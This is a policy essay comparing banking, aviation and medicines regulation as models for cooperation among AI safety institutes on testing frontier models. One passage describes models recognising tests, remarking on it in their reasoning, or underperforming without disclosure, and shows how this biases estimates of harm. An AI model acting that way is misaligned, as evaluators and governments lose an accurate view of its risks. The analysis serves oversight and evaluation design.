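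Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that he supported international coordination but that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame" (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Warsh*, 2026). The Fed expected to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025 but has postponed the part on trading risk. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted three more years of relief, starting in 2027, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. The relief includes a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would need, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*.

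The Commission wanted first to see what the United States and Britain would do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*). It was also planning permanent changes to keep European banks competitive with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). This is the strict-or-lax game from the first section, in which each side fears being the only strict one.

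### Did the Committee fail?

Verdier's account fits much of this history. In his summary on Opinio Juris, he argued that banks gradually got national regulators to apply the 1988 accord more loosely and that the Committee could do almost nothing about it. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, calls the accord a "major exception" to a generally poor record of raising safety standards. He thinks such efforts usually succeed only if one of three groups (regulators, the financial industry or the great powers) strongly supports them and the other two at least go along.

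He blamed both weak monitoring and domestic pressure, and the later peer reviews help to separate the two. Monitoring improved greatly after 2012, and many members responded. But the EU and the United States continued to depart openly from the standards, citing the competitiveness of their banks or the needs of their economies. Better monitoring can correct carelessness and embarrass a government that wants a good reputation, but it can do little about a large country that has decided not to comply.

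In his reply, also on Opinio Juris, Zaring gave more weight to the early achievements than to the later disagreements, and doubted that treaties would have done better. The rise in bank capital during the 1990s supports his emphasis on the early achievements. The EU's experience is consistent with his doubt about treaties, since its banking rules are binding law and the Commission could still soften them when it feared for European banks.

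However, Zaring himself treated the World Trade Organization as an exception among treaty bodies, and its ruling on sardines made the EU change a regulation. So a treaty with a working court can achieve more than a committee, but it is hard to get powerful states to accept one and keep it working. Verdier also thinks great powers prefer informal arrangements, where they can use their influence more easily. A strong banking treaty was probably never an option, and the accord was much better than leaving each country to act alone.

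### What AI safety bodies could copy

The Basel standards are minimum requirements, so a country can join and still set stricter rules. The Network could likewise set minimum rules for testing procedure. For example, members could agree that, before release, somebody other than the developer should test whether each frontier model can help with hacking or biological weapons, and keep full logs. Britain could then add tests for loss of control without the other members' approval.

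Peer review would also suit the Network. Evaluators from two other members could visit an institute, read its logs, rerun a few tests and publish what they found. The Committee took about four years to review all its members, but an AI institute's methods would be badly out of date by then. If each review took three people four weeks, reviewing all ten members over two years would take 60 person-weeks a year, or six from each member. That is a lot for a small institute, but the visits would also train the evaluators.

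The clearest warning from banking is about firms that measure their own risk. AI developers do much of the testing of their own models, and they can release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions if they find it safe. As with the banks, this incentive can bias the results without any dishonesty, because staff may stop looking once they have a reassuring answer.

The Network could borrow the 2013 study's method and have a developer and two institutes test the same model separately. Any disagreement would show how much the result depended on who did the testing.

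American banking rules suggest a way to act on such disagreements. Under the rules that the March proposals would replace, the largest banks calculate their capital requirements using both their own models and standard weights, and must meet the stricter requirement. Similarly, if a developer reports that its model can't break into a certain kind of network and UK AISI gets it to do so, governments should assume that it can, because testers can far more easily miss an ability than report one that the model lacks. This approach requires both testers to have tried to answer the same question, but they don't need a common scale of danger.

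### Where the comparison breaks down

AI evaluators lack a common scale. Two accountants who apply the 1988 weights to the same loans should get nearly the same ratio, and can trace any difference to a particular loan or rule. There is no agreed way to add a model's hacking score to its virology score, or to say what total would be too dangerous. Even a single score can change greatly with the number of attempts, as the Network's joint tests showed.

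The Committee's weights were useful for several years, even though it admitted that they involved "broad-brush judgements" and the 8% was arguably arbitrary too. Governments could perhaps pick an AI benchmark and a limit in the same way, but a benchmark score would be a weaker basis for a rule. Suppose they had agreed in 2025 that any model that solved half of Cybench needed special safeguards. A developer could have stayed under the limit by allowing the model fewer attempts, and a model that exceeded it might have been harmless in biology or unable to attack a real network. A bank could also get round its rule, but £100 million of loans was at least a real quantity that supervisors could check.

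The accord also gave banks four and a half years to comply, and £1 million of capital could absorb the same loss at the end of that period as at the start. AI tests don't stay useful that long. One test, The Last Ones, went from unbeaten to too easy for the best models within months.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2026, evaluators have seen some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and others underperform without disclosing it. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so a tester who finds no such remark can't conclude that the model was unaware. Bank loans are different, because although managers may tidy up the accounts before an inspection, the inspection doesn't make the loans perform better.

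Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. The evaluator will see harm in 5% of tests if the model recognises half of them, and in 1% if it recognises 90%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. More realistic tests would help, and so would records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see.

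A bank can't open without a licence, and its supervisor can inspect its books without its permission and restrict its business if the books are bad. When the members of the Basel Committee agree on a rule, they can apply it at home, or at least begin the process of making it law. The EU AI Office is the only AI safety body that could do anything similar.

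## Aircraft certification: relying on the home regulator

Airliners, like banks, need official permission to operate. Aviation authorities agree on common rules, as bank supervisors do, and also accept much of one another's work. This avoids a great deal of duplicate testing, but it can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after American and European authorities had approved a flight-control system that neither fully understood.

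### How one approval becomes many

The aviation authority in the country where an aircraft is designed reviews the engineering data, carries out inspections and tests, and issues a type certificate if the design meets its safety rules. Other countries generally accept that certificate under bilateral agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those of Airbus.

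An aircraft manufacturer can't choose the most lenient authority to approve its design first. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, which the FAA publishes, each side's agency may accept applications for a first approval only from companies in its own territory. The other agency then validates the design, meaning that it issues its own approval, based largely on the first agency's work.

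How much the validating agency examines depends on the type of project. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, now in their seventh revision, divide projects into "basic" and "non-basic". For a basic project, the validating agency does no technical work. It accepts the other agency's finding that the design complies and issues a certificate, within 15 working days for a design change. Some approvals, such as those for many repairs, don't need an application, which comes close to mutual recognition.

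A project is non-basic if, for example, it involves new technology, an exemption from the rules, or anything on the validating agency's published list of "safety emphasis items". The validating agency can then look more closely, but only at the parts that made the project non-basic. Its engineers write a work plan, and they must state a reason and get their managers' approval before reviewing any document that shows compliance. For everything else, they rely on the home agency "to the maximum extent possible".

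Suppose one American company changes an airliner's cabin lighting, and another replaces cockpit knobs with a touch screen. EASA would probably rely on the FAA's approval of the lighting. But cockpit touch screens are on EASA's list of features it may examine itself, so it could ask how the second company had tested for pilots pressing the wrong thing.

The home agency decides which projects are basic. If the validating agency disagrees, it must still process the project as classified and raise its doubts separately. So the validating agency's choice of what to examine depends heavily on what the home agency and the manufacturer tell it about the design.

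### What the authorities knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and placed them farther forward, which affected how the aircraft's nose rose and fell. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed it down, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

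American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The FAA office in Seattle that mainly oversees Boeing had only about 40 staff in 2021, so it could hardly have checked everything itself. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, and that September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

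EASA knew even less. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's first validation, under an earlier revision of the procedures, concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to it, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers. Nobody had adequately flagged MCAS to EASA as either new or critical.

EASA therefore relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" failure. A rating of "hazardous" or "catastrophic" would have required a more rigorous analysis. Two authorities had approved the aircraft, but the only thorough review of this system was Boeing's flawed one.

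A longer list of things to check might not have been enough, because EASA missed problems in areas it had checked. Its first validation covered the wiring rules and the handling of unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, it found a wiring fault that could have moved the stabiliser (the small rear wing that helps keep the aircraft level) without a command. It also found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do.

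### What a second review is worth

Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. If the second reviewer copies the first, the chance stays at 20%.

Validation falls somewhere in between, and its value depends on how the second reviewer chooses what to examine.

| What the second reviewer does | Chance that both miss the fault |
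|---|---|
| Repeats the whole review independently | 4% |
| Examines a random half of the design | 12% |
| Examines the half that the first reviewer pointed out | 18.4% |
| Copies the first reviewer's conclusion | 20% |

The third row assumes that only a tenth of the faults the first reviewer missed are in the half it pointed out to the second. The chance of missing the fault is then 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.184. This is roughly what happened with MCAS. People rarely point out a danger they haven't noticed, so a second reviewer who follows their directions repeats half the work and adds very little safety.

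AI safety bodies face the same problem when they use one another's results. If UK AISI relies on CAISI's results for a model, it should spend part of its time on randomly chosen tests in areas that CAISI considered unimportant. The aviation agencies do something similar when they audit a sample of basic projects, but only after approval. They normally can't reopen an approval unless the audit reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

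### The crashes and the groundings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered a revised procedure for pilots, and EASA adopted the order the same day. By late November the FAA had estimated that aircraft of this type would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of one per ten million. The FAA concluded that MCAS needed new software but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

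On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day. EASA suspended all flights of the model in Europe on 12 March, including those of foreign airlines. Canada and finally the United States followed on 13 March.

The FAA (2020) explained that it had waited for better satellite data and evidence from the wreckage, which on 13 March established a possible link between the crashes. EASA had acted a day earlier because the causes looked similar. The FAA had stronger evidence when it acted, but it waited for more than it needed. Grounding a safe aircraft for a few days costs airlines money, while another crash could have killed well over a hundred people, and the FAA already had its own estimate from November.

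Europe had the legal right to ground the aircraft and needed little engineering knowledge to do so. Some European states also closed their own airspace. Deciding when the aircraft was safe again was much harder, and a country with no engineers of its own would have had to wait for someone else to decide.

Ethiopia led the investigation into the crash in its territory but asked EASA to help with the flight recorders, which specialists read in Paris. A small AI safety body could likewise lead an inquiry into an incident in its own country while evaluators from a larger body analysed the logs.

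### The joint review and Europe's own

The FAA invited experts from nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. The team, which also included members from the FAA and NASA, met in person for a total of four weeks between May and September 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently.

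The review found that the FAA had too few experienced specialists, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. It did not blame delegation itself, which most authorities use. MCAS changed from a fairly harmless system into a much more aggressive one, but the certification documents were not adequately updated. MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that judged their training needs was not fully aware of it.

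This is a good precedent for the International Network. The United States let Chinese officials take part in a review of its most important aircraft manufacturer. The review covered a limited subject, and it had no say over when the aircraft would fly again. After a serious AI failure, CAISI or UK AISI could invite a similar group to study how it had tested the model.

EASA also wanted to make its own decision. It set four conditions for the aircraft's return, and Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* reported that the FAA's findings alone would not satisfy them. EASA itself had to approve Boeing's design changes and complete a broader design review, investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, and airlines had to train their crews.

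About 20 experts worked on EASA's review of the aircraft for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). The FAA used more than 40 people full-time, so EASA's review took perhaps half as many. Even so, 20 experts would have been more than half of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit in August 2026, and that unit has to cover every frontier model on the European market.

EASA's pilots tested failures in Boeing's simulator and sometimes got different results from those in Boeing's documents. They also found too little evidence that the aircraft could safely make certain high-precision approaches after a sensor failure, so EASA temporarily prohibited those approaches. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods went beyond MCAS, and got the company to agree to improve its methods for later versions of the aircraft.

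EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us", MRO Business Today reported. According to EASA's report, however, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to the simulator. That was reasonable, since EASA knew exactly what it was taking on trust and planned to finish the work later.

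The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed about ten weeks later. Both required the same hardware and software changes. Apart from the ban on some high-precision approaches, the main difference was that EASA explicitly let pilots silence a false stall warning that shook the control column. Because EASA acted independently, European airlines waited longer and faced a temporary restriction, but Boeing did not have to build a separate European version.

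Europe could do this because it still had the legal right to ground an American aircraft, despite years of relying on the FAA, and because certifying Airbus aircraft had given it engineers who could assess one. Most AI safety bodies have no domestic industry to train their staff in this way, so their staff have to learn by running tests.

### The transatlantic arrangement since the crashes

The United States tightened its oversight first. A December 2020 law required extensive changes to the delegation programme and made it illegal to interfere with employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2022 the FAA told manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*.

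EASA has changed the list of what it examines for itself. The current list (EASA, 2025) includes automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the rules on stability and handling, added in September 2021, and requirements for analysing the safety of whole systems, added in December 2025. A design change involving something like MCAS would now be non-basic if the applicant described it accurately.

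The two agencies still rely on each other. They track the hours they spend on validation in order to reduce them, and they still want to shorten their lists. This makes sense for subjects on which they have learned to agree. But a list that grows after accidents is best at catching mistakes similar to those already made, and a manufacturer may again fail to recognise that something new is dangerous.

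Relations between the FAA and EASA have recovered. *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* (Shepardson) reported in June 2026 that the agencies were preparing an agreement to share data. An FAA official expected EASA to validate the two new versions when the FAA certified them or soon afterwards. The FAA has since certified the smaller version, the 737-7, with revised flight-control software and crew alerts, according to Aerospace Testing International.

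In July the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, a power the FAA had withdrawn in 2019. Europe is therefore again relying on a home regulator that delegates some of its work to the manufacturer, though US and European regulators now know more about what can go wrong.

### Models that change every week

An aircraft's design is fixed when an authority approves it, and the manufacturer needs approval for later changes. The developer of an AI model may change its safeguards, tools and hidden instructions every week. Validating a basic aircraft change can take 15 working days even with no technical review, and a model that changed weekly would change three times in that period.

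A model that could only write text in March might be able to send e-mails and run code in April, with the same weights. A tester's report from March would still be accurate about the weights but a poor guide to what the product could do. Safety documents can become outdated even in an industry that changes slowly. Boeing made MCAS more powerful while parts of the safety paperwork still described the older design.

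AI safety bodies could sort changes by significance, as aviation regulators do. A developer might have to tell its testers before it weakened a safeguard or gave a model control of a new tool, but could record smaller changes in a monthly log. The testers would check a random sample from the log so that they didn't rely entirely on the developer's judgment of which changes were small.

### Harm without market entry

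EASA could protect people in Europe from the 737 MAX by keeping it out of European airspace. A government can stop local companies from selling an AI model, but an agent running abroad can still attack the country's networks, as one did in the Medicare breach. The attacker doesn't need market approval, and the victims may never have heard of the model.

Refusing approval therefore protects a country much less in AI than in aviation. It can keep a bad chatbot out of hospitals, but only the developer, the company running the computers or a government with power over them can shut down an agent in another country. This makes good relations with the home regulator more important for AI, although that regulator also has less power. CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft.

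Regulators also can't recall published model weights as they can aircraft. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing changed it, and the same aircraft returned to service. A government can order websites to remove weights and companies to stop using them, but it can't find every private copy, and criminals will ignore the order. Even if the developer releases a corrected version, people who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

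Relying on another authority and intervening after an accident is tolerable for aircraft, because intervention prevents the next accident. For open-weight models, a second authority's check has to come before release. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. If they had found that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, another government would have had very little time to check the result and persuade Moonshot to wait.

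## Medicines: shared reviews and separate decisions

The medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom work together as the Access Consortium. They review some new drugs jointly before any of the five has approved them, and then each regulator decides alone whether to allow the drug in its own country. In aviation, by contrast, the second authority usually starts from the first one's finished work. Four of the regulators began working together in 2007, and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) joined in 2020. Their countries have more than 150 million patients, according to MHRA's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing and improve patient access* (2026).

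The Access Consortium's *Terms of Reference* (2023) use the World Health Organization's definition of reliance, under which an authority may give significant weight to another's assessment but "remains independent, responsible and accountable regarding the decisions taken". If British reviewers miss a side effect that later harms Canadians, Health Canada is still accountable for approving the drug.

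Britain also has a route closer to mutual recognition, under which it can accept a major regulator's approval within 60 days. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) explains that this route excludes cell and tissue therapies and active substances that are the first of their kind. So Britain accepts foreign decisions most readily on drugs that resemble ones it already knows. A frontier model often has abilities that no earlier model had, so an AI safety body should be at least as reluctant to accept another body's decision about it.

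A regulator can join the Consortium only if it already evaluates medicines from scratch, has comparable skills and writes its reports in English. Every existing member must agree. These rules help ensure that each member could still do the work itself, but they shut out the regulators that most need help. Skerritt and colleagues suggest admitting countries such as Brazil and South Korea as observers, which the terms currently forbid. The International Network would very likely lose some of its smaller members if it copied the entry rules.

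### One application, several regulators

A company can apply to any two or more of the five regulators. It sends each the same evidence on how it makes the drug, what laboratory and animal studies found, and how patients fared in trials. The regulators divide these parts among themselves for review, according to who has staff available. Each regulator separately reviews the part of the application that is specific to its country, which covers matters such as labels.

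The Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), last updated in 2025, set this timetable for a standard review:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least three months before filing | The company tells each regulator that it wants a joint review |
| 0 | The regulators accept the application |
| 90 | Each regulator sends the others a report on its part |
| 120 | After checking one another's reports, the regulators send one merged list of questions |
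| 150 or 180 | The company replies |
| 195 or 225 | The regulators finish assessing the replies and checking those assessments |
| 225 or 255 | Joint work ends, after a second round of questions if necessary |
| 300 | Target date for the national decisions |

The merged list starts with the questions that all the regulators share. Questions that only one country needs are labelled with its initials, so A1 comes from Australia and CH1 from Switzerland. The company answers the shared questions once, in a reply that goes to all the regulators.

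Each regulator reviews its part under its own national guidelines. If another country's rules require more, that country's regulator does the extra evaluation itself. Every participant also holds the evidence behind the reports and can look at any of it. This is a big improvement on EASA's first review of the 737 MAX.

### Scemblix: one review and different patients

The Swiss company Novartis applied for approval of Scemblix, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in all five countries in July and August 2021. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Scemblix* describes how the regulators divided the work. Canada assessed how well the drug worked, and Britain assessed its safety in patients. Switzerland reviewed the laboratory and animal studies, Singapore the active ingredient and Australia the finished tablets.

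The main trial had 233 patients who had already tried at least two drugs of the same general type. After 24 weeks, 26% of those taking Scemblix reached the trial's target for reducing the disease, compared with 13% of those taking an older drug, bosutinib. Health Canada critically read its partners' reports on the parts they had reviewed, and went back to the evidence where necessary.

| Country | Approval | Which adults in the chronic phase could take it |
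|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 15 June 2022 | Those who had tried two or more drugs of this type and had no known T315I mutation |
| Canada | 22 June 2022 | Those who had tried two or more drugs of this type |
| Australia | 14 July 2022 | The same group as in Canada, plus anyone with the T315I mutation |

Singapore's regulator, HSA (2022), announced in September that it had approved Scemblix for the same group as Canada.

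The difference mattered to patients with the T315I mutation. The mutation makes the cancer resistant to four older drugs, according to the *Australian Public Assessment Report for Scemblix* (2023) from Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). Australians with the mutation could take Scemblix without first trying two other drugs, while the British licence excluded patients with the mutation. Novartis's original proposal to the TGA had not mentioned the mutation. So a joint review can leave regulators free to disagree about something important.

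Each regulator publishes its own report, so a doctor who wants to know why Britain and Australia differed has to compare long documents written for other purposes. The regulators could have explained the disagreement in a short joint note with little effort.

The joint review was not especially fast either. Health Canada took 313 days from filing to approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the drug priority. It received an application in June 2021 and approved the drug that October, about eight months before Britain did.

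### Where the time savings come from

Skerritt and colleagues count 60 new active substances approved through the Consortium by the end of 2023. This total probably counts some drugs more than once because several countries approved them, and no single public database lists all the drugs. MHRA's *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives* lists 13 British approvals between May 2022 and October 2025, including new uses for existing drugs.

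Skerritt and colleagues, two of whom work for the drug company Eli Lilly, also report how Access drugs compared with others in 2019–2023. The filing delay is the time between a company's first application anywhere and its application in a given country.

| Country | Median filing delay shorter by | Median review shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days |
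| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days |

Most of the gain came from companies applying sooner. Companies choose which drugs to submit through Access and may pick those they already plan to launch early worldwide, so the Consortium may not account for all the days gained. Still, one application to several countries is more attractive than one to Singapore alone.

More recent Swiss figures also suggest a modest effect on the review itself. In 2025, new drugs took 395 days from application to approval through Access, compared with 413 days for all new drugs, according to the *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

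### Project Orbis and its American lead

All five Access members also take part in Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 to speed up the approval of cancer drugs abroad. The other partners are Brazil, Israel and Japan. The FDA coordinates the choice of drugs, which must meet its criteria for priority review. As in Access, each country makes its own final decision.

MHRA's *Project Orbis* describes three types of cooperation. If a company applies in Britain within about a month of applying to the FDA, British reviewers can attend FDA meetings and may be able to decide at about the same time as the FDA. With a longer gap, they can still attend the meetings but will decide later. Once the FDA has decided, it can only send them its finished reports. Skerritt and colleagues found that this last type was the most common.

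Orbis has handled more drugs than Access. By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer drugs or new uses through it, and Canada had approved 70. Compared with reviews of other cancer drugs, the median Orbis review was 77 days shorter in Canada, 94 in Singapore and 120 in Switzerland, but 23 days longer in Australia and 50 in Brazil. The partners get a great deal of American expertise, but they depend on the FDA to choose the drugs and run the scheme.

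American drug pricing policy may already be reducing what other countries get from Project Orbis. In *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, Ringger and Wissinger report a noticeable fall in participation in 2025, which coincided with a US policy of tying American drug prices to lower prices abroad. They work for a consultancy and warn that the 2025 data are still incomplete. A company that sells a cancer drug cheaply in Switzerland might have to cut its price in the much larger American market, so it has a reason to delay its Swiss application.

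The FDA has also lost staff. Richard Pazdur, who used to run its cancer centre, and Janet Woodcock, another former FDA leader, said the agency was strained and short of expertise, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency*. By September 2026 new hiring had made up for only a little of the loss, according to a headline in *Recon* (Craven, 2026). It isn't yet clear whether the loss of staff has delayed approvals abroad. A partner that reviews the evidence itself could carry on with less help from the FDA, but one that mostly waits for American reports would have to find reviewers quickly.

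Canada depends heavily on other regulators to inspect foreign drug factories. In the year to March 2025, Health Canada inspected 47 foreign sites in person and relied on information from the FDA and other partners for another 2,086 inspections, according to CP24's *Canada's reliance on foreign regulators to inspect drug makers is concerning* (2025). If half of those 2,086 came from the FDA and the FDA cut them by a tenth, Canada would lose information from about 104 inspections, more than twice the number it carried out abroad itself.

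Access is less exposed than Orbis to one country's politics because its members have equal status and the chair rotates every six months. If one member lost half its reviewers, the other four could divide its share of the work. A group of AI safety bodies led by CAISI would have the same weakness as Orbis, as Britain's loss of access to American models in September suggests. A group of medium-sized bodies would be more stable but could offer its members less access to models.

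### Agreements, consent and common guidelines

The Consortium's members share documents under two-way confidentiality agreements and memoranda of understanding, according to the TGA's *Access Consortium*. They use a secure platform that only authorised staff can open, and treat everything on it as confidential unless told otherwise. The Consortium doesn't rest on a treaty, and a member can leave with six months' notice.

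The applicant also has to agree. In Access, the company chooses a joint review and names the regulators it will apply to. In Orbis, it signs a separate letter for each foreign regulator, stating which information the FDA may share and why. FDA's *Project Orbis* includes a template for these letters. Separate letters are more precise than a general promise of openness, and they would suit AI developers, who might trust Britain with an unreleased model but not every other member of the Network.

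The exchange is useful because the regulators share technical guidelines. All five follow one international council's standards for evidence about medicines and a separate scheme's standards for manufacturing, so a Swiss reviewer knows roughly what a Singaporean report on a drug's ingredients should contain. With the Network's guidance, AI safety bodies could likewise know roughly what to expect in each other's reports on the tests it covers.

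### A shared AI review

AI safety bodies could adapt the Access procedure to a new model in seven steps, some of which they already take.

| Step | What the bodies would do | Closest practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One test plan | Agree on the questions, settings and number of attempts, and get the developer's written consent to sharing | Members agreed on prompts and software before the Network's first hacking tests |
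| 2. Divided work | Give each body one area to test | Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked data, and the UK led those on hacking |
| 3. Mutual checking | Read one another's reports and rerun a random sample | Three members checked Singapore's English marks |
| 4. Merged questions | Send the developer one list, with national questions marked | No published example |
| 5. Shared confidential report | Combine the findings for members only | Britain and the United States could compare findings on two models before publishing joint reports |
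| 6. Separate conclusions | Let each body advise its own government | Members are free to do so, but the Network gives no verdicts |
| 7. Reasons for differing | Publish a short note on any disagreement | No published example |

Suppose the shared report finds that a new model helps with one in five mobile-money scams in Kiswahili, but almost never with scams in English. Kenya might warn its phone companies while Britain does nothing. Both decisions would be reasonable, because far more Kenyans could lose money. If each country published a page explaining its decision, Tanzania could decide which country's situation was closer to its own.

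Sharing the work could save a lot of time. Suppose that five bodies each want to test a model in five areas, and that each area takes one person 20 days. Working alone, each body needs 100 days. If each body tests one area fully and spends four days checking the others' work on each of the remaining four, it needs 36 days.

Sharing might also catch more mistakes. Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, and each of the four partners rechecks a random fifth of the work. A partner then has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of catching a fault that the first tester missed. The chance that everyone misses it is

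0.2 × 0.84^4 ≈ 0.10,

or 10%, half the risk of relying on one tester. This assumes that the testers make independent mistakes. If the common plan leaves out a danger, all five will probably miss it, so each body should keep some time for tests of its own choosing.

Dividing the work also means that a body that always tests for biological risks will eventually have nobody who can judge a hacking test. The five could take turns at each kind of test, though a body's first test in an unfamiliar area would probably take longer and need closer checking.

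### Developers have little reason to apply

Drug companies go through these reviews because they can't legally market a new medicine in Canada or Australia without approval. Apart from the EU AI Office, AI safety bodies have no comparable control over market access. A developer that refuses a joint review by Britain, Canada and Japan can usually still release its model in all three countries.

A small country can block a drug, but a company may still serve larger markets first. For drugs approved in 2025, companies applied in Switzerland a median of 569 days after their first application elsewhere, according to Swissmedic. The delay was 670 days for Canada and 700 for Australia. Cooperation seems to have shortened these delays. Skerritt and colleagues found that companies filed Access drugs 68 to 93 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs.

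AI bodies could offer the same convenience, with one set of meetings and one list of questions instead of five. This would appeal to developers that already wanted outside testing, but it would not persuade those that didn't. Governments could add some pressure by requiring a joint review before their ministries buy a model. A law requiring a review before release would be much stronger, but each parliament would have to pass its own.

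In medicine, the company also does more of the testing. Novartis ran the trials and the regulators checked its evidence, whereas an AI safety body usually has to run the tests itself. If developers had to submit their own results with full logs, safety bodies could check more models with the same staff. The bodies should still rerun a random sample of the tests to guard against bias.

### Reviews that take too long

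The target for a decision is 300 days in a standard Access review and 180 in a priority review. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released three successors by November. A 300-day review of Mythos Preview would not have finished until February 2027.

AI safety bodies already work much faster than medicines regulators do in an Access review. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release, whereas the first round of mutual checking in an Access review takes 25 days. The American voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Shrinking the Access timetable to 30 days would leave nine days for the first tests, two and a half for checking one another's reports, and three for the developer's replies.

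This might be possible if the bodies signed the confidentiality agreements, wrote the common tests and divided the work before a model arrived, then spent the nine days running the tests. But they would have little time to investigate a surprising result, and a developer could use up much of the schedule by answering late.

During the pandemic, the Consortium found work-sharing too slow for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, so its members shared information instead, according to Skerritt and colleagues. AI bodies could do the same with an urgent model. Whichever body had access would test it and warn the others, and a fuller joint review could follow after release. That review would come too late to stop a dangerous open-weight model, but it could improve the tests for the next model.

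### Tests that have to stay secret

Medicines regulators mostly keep documents confidential to protect companies' trade secrets. Publishing an AI test can make its results unreliable or help an attacker, whereas publishing the design of a leukaemia trial doesn't change how the cancer cells respond to the drug.

Some material would therefore have to stay out of the shared report. Thurnherr's rules on what institutes should share would keep much of it from the wider Network, and the United States would not hand over its classified tests. The partners would lose the best feature of an Access review, which is that everyone can consult the underlying evidence.

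They could recover part of it by sending questions to the body that holds the secret test. For example, Canada could write ten new hacking tasks, and UK AISI could run them alongside its private ones and return only the scores for both. If the model did much worse on Canada's tasks than on British tasks of similar difficulty, Canada would learn that the developer might have trained it on the British ones, without seeing any of them.
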